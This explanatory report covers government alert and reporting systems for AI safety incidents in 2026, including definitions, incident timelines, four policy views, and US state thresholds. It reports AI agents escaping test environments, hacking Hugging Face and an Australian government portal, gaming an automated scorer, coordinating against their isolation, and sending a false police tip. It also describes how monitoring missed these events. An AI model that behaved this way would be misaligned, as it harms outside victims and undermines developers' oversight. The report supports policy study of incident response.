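# Government alert systems for AI safety incidents: their purpose and who should design them

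## What an AI incident alert system is and why governments began building them

An AI incident alert system is the set of rules and channels through which a government learns that an AI system has failed dangerously, or nearly has, and warns those who need to know. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have had similar systems for decades, but they are new in AI. California and the European Union already had laws requiring frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to report certain failures, but most work on alert systems dates from the second half of 2026. By then, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) were known to have broken into the computers of outside companies and of an Australian government agency while their developers were training or testing them.

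### Incidents, near misses, reports and alerts

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. Legislators define the term differently, notably in whether they require actual harm. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

In October 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) and NIST (the federal institute for technical standards) published voluntary guidance that uses a narrower term, *control incident*. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the term covers events in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator placed on the task or the means of human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company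 is harmed. The term excludes events caused mainly by an attacker steering the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target, though one event can be both.

A series of events at OpenAI shows how these categories differ. OpenAI's technical report on how its agents came to breach Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, starts two months before the breach. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried and failed to get onto the internet, which OpenAI had blocked it from accessing. That was a near miss. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened. Under the October definition, this looks like a control incident. In July agents broke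 into Hugging Face, which was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. Safety engineers care about near misses because they can come months before a serious incident, as this one did.

An *incident report* is an account of an event that someone, usually the company whose system was involved, sends to an authority. An *alert* is a warning that is passed on to people who may need to act, such as other developers, victims, the public, or another government. People use the two terms loosely, but the difference matters because a government can build an excellent system for collecting reports and never issue an alert.

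### Three directions of traffic

The phrase "alert system" covers information moving in three directions, and a proposal for one of them often passes for a proposal for all.

State laws in the US and the EU's AI Act require companies to report some AI incidents to governments, though *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly does. These reports are most useful when they are full and frank, which usually requires keeping them confidential.

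Governments tell industry and the public about AI incidents. On 4 August 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress, an agent reportedly tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. A public warning can leave out most of what a confidential report contains, but it has to come quickly.

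Governments also alert one another to incidents, though not always. Frontier developers are based in a handful of countries, but their AI agents can reach servers anywhere. An American official may well hear of an intrusion in Canberra or Berlin before the victim does, and someone then has to decide whether to pass the information on.

Public databases of AI incidents do not fill these gaps. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor collects and classifies events from reputable news sources. It can therefore record only what the press has already reported, and several of the 2026 failures stayed out of the press for months.

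### From detection to correction

For an alert system to work, someone has to detect an event, classify it and notify an authority. The authority then assesses the report and warns others. Afterward, someone investigates the causes and the developer corrects them. The breach of an Australian health statistics portal went through most of these steps slowly, and it is unusually well documented. In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to compile a timeline.

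Early on 19 June, an OpenAI research agent studying medical spending broke into a portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI discovered this only by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded the case by 12 August. Nobody preserves evidence or repairs anything until somebody detects the event. The weakness in the portal was still there when Services Australia's staff confirmed it on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had found it, and any human attacker could have found it in the meantime.

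How an incident is classified determines which channel the report goes through. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", which usually means a flaw in the recipient's software, and sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email did mention that an OpenAI model had got into the server, but a message that looks like a bug report is queued with other bug reports. Classification can also lead a company not to disclose an incident. Google's Gemini model entered the websites of three companies during a test, and Google did not disclose this because it did not regard the event as "misalignment", roughly a model acting against its developers' intentions. It preferred the term "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and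 the Wall Street Journal. That may be correct as a judgement about the model, but the owners of the websites had an interest in knowing that something had got in, whether or not the model was misaligned.

The next step is notification. OpenAI let 29 days pass after 12 August before it emailed Services Australia, at 2.42 am on 10 September, and nobody there looked at the email until the following afternoon. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. Early reports are often wrong, which is a reason to wait. But Services Australia needed very little information to start checking its own server, and a two-line message in August would probably have been enough.

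The government was responsible for the rest of the delay. The agency's cybersecurity team did not begin validating the report until after the weekend, on Monday 14 September. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the matter nine days after OpenAI's email. A legal deadline for companies would not have shortened this delay, because it binds only the sender. When assessment fails, a serious report stays with people who have no authority to act on it or no reason to think it unusual.

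Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened. Detection took up to 54 of those days, OpenAI waited another 29 before writing to the government, and the government's own handling took 14.

The tabled messages show officials worrying about publicity, specifically that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A warning is of more practical use to people such as the owners of similar portals and other developers whose agents do similar work. For example, an outside firm called Irregular ran the Gemini test, and according to Bot Mutiny, The Verge linked the same firm to similar incidents involving Meta and OpenAI. A prompt warning might have led other developers to re-examine their own tests with Irregular. How much it would have prevented depends on when Google learned of the intrusions, which is unclear.

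OpenAI's actions in the days before the Hugging Face breach show what happens when a company corrects a problem without investigating its cause. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the company's research network. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop. After a second alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, closed the weaknesses it had found, told the software's maker the next day, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents were on the open internet again by another route. OpenAI had repaired the software without asking why its agents were attacking it, and the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages the agents were sending one another.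 The software's maker got a prompt warning because the software industry has a settled custom of telling vendors about flaws, but there was no equally settled custom for telling anyone what the agents had done.

### The events of 2026

Between July and October 2026, a series of disclosures made this specialist subject a concern for heads of government. The table lists the dates of five events.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the victim or government learned | When the public learned |
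|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 8–13 July; Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July | Early alerts 27 June and 5 July; suspicious activity 19 July; link to Hugging Face 20 July | Hugging Face knew of a breach by 16 July; OpenAI told it of the link 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email 10 September, seen 11 September | 24 September |
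| Gemini enters three companies' websites during an outside firm's test | May | Unclear, perhaps late July | Unclear | About 19 September |
| Claude files 20 visa applications on a live State Department site | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | By October | October |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

The Hugging Face breach was the largest. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents obtained production credentials, some internal data and four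 private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the breach itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

METR's inquiry examined why the agents acted as they did, which OpenAI's repairs in early July had not addressed. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked, which is a reason to check the tasks as well as the network. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July and could redact what METR published. METR took no fee and reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It did not examine OpenAI's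 response to the incident or check the claims in OpenAI's report. The dates on which OpenAI noticed something wrong, which matter most for judging an alert system, therefore rest on OpenAI's word.

Documents from parliament provide a second source on the Medicare breach. Sources differ by a day on when it happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated it to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States at the time. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, but the case still mattered politically. It was the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), and Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for both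 the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Much less is known about the Gemini intrusions. Google confirmed them after the Wall Street Journal reported them. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) attributes them to a badly configured test and says Gemini reportedly took no information. Google says the model stopped each time and "acted appropriately". Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, which would put its discovery of the intrusions in late July, but they do not give an exact date.

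Neither of Anthropic's two cases involved a break-in. In one, the company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In the other, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

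Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal, which seems fair. The Philadelphia police nonetheless called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic took most of that time to notice the tip, then told the police within a week or two, so better monitoring would have helped much more than a reporting deadline. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

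Anthropic's two cases were the only ones in which the public first heard from the developer. Hugging Face revealed its own breach, the Australian prime minister revealed the Medicare one, and journalists revealed the Gemini intrusions. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites to use as message boards, after a Reuters investigation (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators. Several places had legal reporting duties throughout this period, but none of those duties brought these events to light. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below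 their state's threshold for a mandatory report.

Asking companies about incidents afterwards has not worked well either. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Members of Congress wrote on 10 August to ask, among other things, whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anomalous activity before 23 July. Rep. Casar's office repeated the question in a follow-up letter, complaining that Anthropic's reply had not addressed it.

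### What governments did

The US government acted within days of Anthropic's October report. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI that President Trump had unveiled at the start of the month, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials. The guidance on control incidents, all of it voluntary, came out the next day. It asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse root causes before they restart a system, and it opens channels for sharing near misses as well as incidents.

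European law already required reports of serious incidents. OpenAI had told the EU AI Office about Hugging Face, but the Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and its government now has a stronger case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

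These governments are responding to much the same events but building different systems, because two questions remain open. The first is what an alert system should achieve. If the purpose is to stop an intrusion before it spreads, OpenAI would have had to warn somebody by 5 July, when it knew only that agents had seized an internal service. If the purpose is to learn why agents behave this way, the detailed reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August were worth waiting for. A government that wants to hold a company responsible needs a reliable record of who knew what on which day. The second question is who should write the rules. The US government has chosen a defence official to design its reporting process, but the companies that would have to report have most of the knowledge of how agents fail.

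## Four views of what the system is for and who should write it

By December 2026, four views had attracted distinct groups of supporters. Safety researchers tend to want a system that finds the causes of failures and keeps them from recurring. Some lawyers, academics and legislators want courts and voters to be able to judge the companies. Senior US officials want warning early enough to contain the damage. The developers who signed a White House pact in September propose to police themselves, with outside auditors checking their work. Many of these people would welcome all four results but disagree about which to protect when two conflict, as when a company will give a full account only to someone who promises not to publish it.

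### A system for learning from failures

Supporters of this view observe that the cause of an agent's misbehavior usually remains after someone has repaired the damage. OpenAI's repairs in early July, for example, held for only a day after testing resumed. Other developers would have learned very little from a list of compromised servers. METR's finding that many of the agents were attempting impossible tasks was more useful, because any developer can check its own training tasks for the same mistake.

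*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which predates these events, lists several uses for a collection of incident reports. A government could use them to prevent past harms from recurring, spot new kinds of risk and test whether safeguards work, and insurers could use them to estimate risk. None of these uses requires deciding who was to blame. The paper counts events that could have done harm as incidents, along with those that did, because a near miss is about as informative as a disaster for most of these purposes.

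Drawing on a review of earlier literature, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident count, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The policy goal largely determines the other choices. For instance, a system meant to find causes can let an engineer report anonymously, whereas a court will usually want a named witness.

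Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI is the fullest recent statement of the learning view. Kara accepts that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach found concrete lessons for building safer systems, but objects that their limited scope left important questions open. A company that volunteers for an inquiry also decides its scope. Existing law does not solve this problem. California's reporting duty did not cover the breach, and EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, so a company could comply fully with EU law while its competitors remain liable to repeat its mistake.

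Kara makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This is where the main events of 2026 began.
3. Require an independent investigation when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which Hugging Face could not do for itself.
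5. Specify which data developers must keep, so that investigators have something to examine.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting *safe harbours*, which are promises to limit how an authority can use a report against the company that filed it.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and see that the rest of the industry hears the lessons.

Six of the seven would place new demands on developers, and only the safe harbour offers them anything in return. That idea predates the current crisis. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, arguing that developers are reluctant to disclose anything that adds to their legal exposure. For voluntary schemes, it also suggested something like a bond, which a developer would pay before joining and get back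 in stages for as long as it took part in good faith. A developer that stopped reporting after an embarrassing failure would therefore lose money.

Kara's recommendations would need legislation or regulation, so the learning view does not exclude lawmakers. The main reason for giving safety specialists a large part in writing the rules is that much of the content is technical. Someone has to decide what counts as a near miss in a training run with thousands of agents, and which logs would let an investigator reconstruct what those agents did.

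### A system for holding companies to account

When a company's agent breaks into somebody else's computers, that person may want an explanation, an apology or compensation from the company. A confidential report to a technical agency provides none of these. It also does little to change the incentives of a developer that gains from moving fast while its failures harm outsiders.

Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that developers' incentives must change. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. He thinks the American public suffers the consequences of those decisions. If he is right,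 an incident report would be useful mainly as evidence.

This purpose calls for different evidence from what an engineer would collect. On 29 September the New York Times reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach and that executives had pressed for faster testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the executives had brushed the warnings aside. This explains little about why the agents attacked, but a voter or a judge would want to know it. The members of Congress who questioned Anthropic in August wanted similar information.

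Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have already filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Duball writes that they rely on a California computer fraud statute and reject the defence that the agents were acting autonomously. The law is unsettled enough that Anthropic, in its share prospectus, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of doubt about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Supporters of accountability can take that uncertainty as a reason for legislatures to act, because a statute that specifies what a developer must report, and when, gives courts a definite standard for judging the developer's conduct.

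In the United States, those are mostly state legislatures. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress had demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack. But the president opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had made an earlier House blueprint for AI policy obsolete, and called consensus "elusive".

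New York's RAISE Act, one of the resulting state laws, requires developers of frontier models to adopt safety protocols, test their models, undergo regular audits and report incidents. It also creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University consider the law an important step but think it covers too little. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), they make five arguments that, if accepted, would together move much of the reporting work away from frontier developers.

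Matias and Zhang begin with whom the Act covers. It identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, which are limited evidence of what an agent can do once someone has given it tools and deployed it. They would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, what tools it has and where it is running. As an example of what the current test can miss, they cite University of Toronto research from June 2026 showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. They also point to the hundreds of thousands of agent tools already in circulation by early 2026.

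The second argument is about who can see an incident. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot observe it. A reporting duty on the developer alone will miss incidents on those machines, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to all the companies that adapt and deploy a model.

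They also question whether anyone could trust the results, for two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. There are also no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so two companies might describe the same event in ways that nobody could compare, and publishing both descriptions would not help the public much.

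Finally, they argue that the Act gives some of those it covers a reason not to report. Kara sees the same problem and would experiment with safe harbours. Matias and Zhang propose making reporting cheaper and easier, and setting strong standards for recording and limiting conflicts of interest. Those standards would affect investigators as well as companies, since an expert who depends on a developer for access or income may hesitate to publish something damaging about it.

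### A system for early warning

National security officials worry instead that an attack will be over before anyone who could stop it hears about it. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, so even a very good report in August could not have helped contain it. A government can do things in those days that a developer cannot, such as warning the operators of power grids and hospitals, or telephoning another government to explain that the intrusion it is seeing is an accident.

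Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this reasoning to relations with China. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, he said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He compared AI with any other activity that crosses borders and said that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. The national security criterion would exclude many cases that interest safety researchers, such as an agent that tried and failed to get onto the internet.

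An alert system also suits the administration's wider policy. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. Developers would have to provide information for prompt warnings, but they would not have to train or release models more slowly.

Within the United States, the Super Intelligence Force holds this view most clearly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. In October, the force demanded that companies report rogue behaviour and correct it at once. Claude's stray visa applications, an apparently harmless case, had prompted the demand. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) describes it as a rare effort by this administration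 to exert more power over the developers.

The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the reporting system Michael is to build will give early warnings about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or other trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Because jailbreaks involve a person misusing the model, Michael's list goes beyond the control incidents in the federal guidance, which exclude events caused mainly by an attacker. Somebody trying to contain an attack has good reason to want a list this broad, because in the first hours it may be impossible to tell whether an agent is acting on its own or on a criminal's instructions.

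One argument for having the executive run the system is that it can start at once. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account of the meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

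The drawback of moving quickly is that the Force has little formal power. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. But its members have powers of their own. Ferguson, who helps lead the Force, also heads the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. Two of the companies that the Force wants to hear from would therefore be reporting to a body led in part by one of their investigators.

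The system is also likely to be closed. An official trying to contain an intrusion will want to warn the people who can act and perhaps nobody else, since a public announcement could draw attention to a weakness that hasn't been fixed. Hiscott and colleagues reported that in August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities.

### Sharing led by the developers

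President Trump has argued for leaving the work to industry. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters on 29 September, adding that they are very complex. Developers have the logs, the models and most of the people who understand them. No agency had the access needed to run the search that found the Medicare breach.

Companies can also act without waiting for a statute. Matias and Zhang, who want much more than self-regulation, note that after the Hugging Face breach other developers quickly found similar, previously undisclosed incidents. Meta was among the companies that came forward. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that on 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents with it.

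Developers had a channel for telling one another about dangers before any of this happened. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had brokered an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the three kinds of information it covers:

- flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI systems
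- attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them
- capabilities that could do large-scale harm to society

The agreement, which predates the events of 2026, covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and the institute found its implementation unclear. An agent that leaves its test environment unprompted might come under the first or third heading, but no heading describes it directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* does include loss of control among the risks to be managed, and argues that managing them depends on getting usable information to the right people in time.

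#### The White House Accord

The industry view received official backing on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, and nobody asked any European company to sign. The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures.

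Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives a full account of its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or otherwise enter them in unintended ways.
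- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but commits the companies to them regardless. All reporting in the four layers goes up within the company, from engineers and auditors to the board. Mascellino describes no requirement for a company to tell a victim, a competitor or the government about an incident, although an auditor who found one would presumably press the board to do so.

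Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". At the same event, the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Accord originally had no penalties or deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the companies and the Force agreed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

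The signatories do not all see the Accord the same way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned", which implies that developers have a commercial reason to behave well. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were more guarded. Both called the Accord a start, and Zuckerberg said that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do".

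One possible next step is a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, which is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set one up for AI safety and security standards. Compared with the Accord, this would give the companies a standing institution and a common set of rules. The body could also discipline a member that hid an incident, if the companies gave it that power.

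Many outside the industry doubt that companies can do this. In May, the White House was reportedly considering a working group to oversee testing before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed this as an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026).

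Microsoft, one of the two companies that declined to sign, now argues for binding rules as well. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) describes AI development as a race "being run without rules" and calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It says governments should build the tests on emerging industry standards and involve industry experts from the start, but keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions.

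For incidents, Microsoft would separate three activities that other proposals often combine. Companies would be legally required to report critical incidents, as defined by the government. They would work with officials to contain and repair the damage. Vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs would go through a protected channel. The plan draws on each of the other views, and it supports using industry expertise without supporting industry control.

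### Where the four views agree and where they part

Supporters of all four views want someone other than the developer's own engineers to check what happened, and they expect a failure to lead to a repair. Even the Accord, the lightest of the proposals, provides for an external auditor. The five disagreements are about which events to report, how far to protect those who report them, what should follow, how fast the process should move and who should write the rules. Not everyone has taken a position on every point. The Force, for example, has not yet published the rules for its reporting system, so the entries for early warning rest on its statements so far.

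| | Learning | Public accountability | Early warning | Industry-led sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed:** someone else should check | Independent investigators | Courts, state agencies and the public | Federal officials | External auditor and board committee |
| **Agreed:** failures should lead to repairs | Repair plan, with follow-up | Liability makes neglect expensive | Immediate correction | Internal team and board see to it |
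| **Threshold** | Low: includes near misses, even in training and tests | Depends on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, whoever deploys it | Wide for companies (breaches, hacks, jailbreaks); national security incidents for other governments | Largely up to each company; Microsoft wants a legal duty for critical incidents |
| **Protection for those who report** | Pilot safe harbours | Keep liability; make reporting cheaper and easier | None announced | Confidential sharing between companies; Microsoft wants a protected channel for near misses |
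| **What follows a report** | Inquiry into causes, then lessons for the whole industry | Published findings, and lawsuits or penalties where justified | Containment and warnings to those at risk | Internal correction, audit and shared good practice |
| **Speed** | Early first report, with time for a full inquiry | Fixed legal deadlines, and a record that will stand up in court | Immediate | No common deadline for reporting incidents |
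| **Authorship** | Lawmakers, with safety specialists shaping the content | Legislatures | The executive, through the Force | Developers, perhaps through a self-regulatory body |

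## Which events should have to be reported

GovAI notes that California officials judged that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout so far had clearly met that threshold. New York and Illinois will apply almost the same threshold from January. These laws mostly define an incident by the harm it does, and as far as is known, the agents of 2026 injured nobody. The test in October's federal guidance is whether an agent broke limits set by its operator, and many more of the year's events meet it.

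### Critical safety incidents in three states

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. These developers must report any *critical safety incident*, which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or takes a copy, and death or bodily injury results.
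- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception that an evaluation sets out to provoke does not count.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

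The Hugging Face breach was the right kind of event to require a report, but it was far too small. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded their developer's control, but nobody died and nothing suggests damage approaching a billion dollars. OpenAI's loss of control did not qualify by itself because it injured nobody.

The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. Many of the agents were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The exception for evaluations does not obviously apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their honesty. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase SB 53 does not define. In practice the developer makes the first judgement, and has an interest in deciding that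 the risk has not increased.

The rule on stolen weights is even odder. A developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights under this heading until the theft leads to death or injury, even though the thief can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule provides limited early warning because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Except in cases of deception, the harm must therefore have begun before the deadline can apply.

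The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The last item shows that SB 53 already covers models the public has never used. What those models did in 2026, however, was not harmful enough to require a report. Kara's proposal to cover training, evaluation and internal use would therefore change less in California than the proposal to cover near misses.

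#### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's four categories almost word for word. New York moved towards California's wording before its own law took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it aligned some key definitions with California's SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way.

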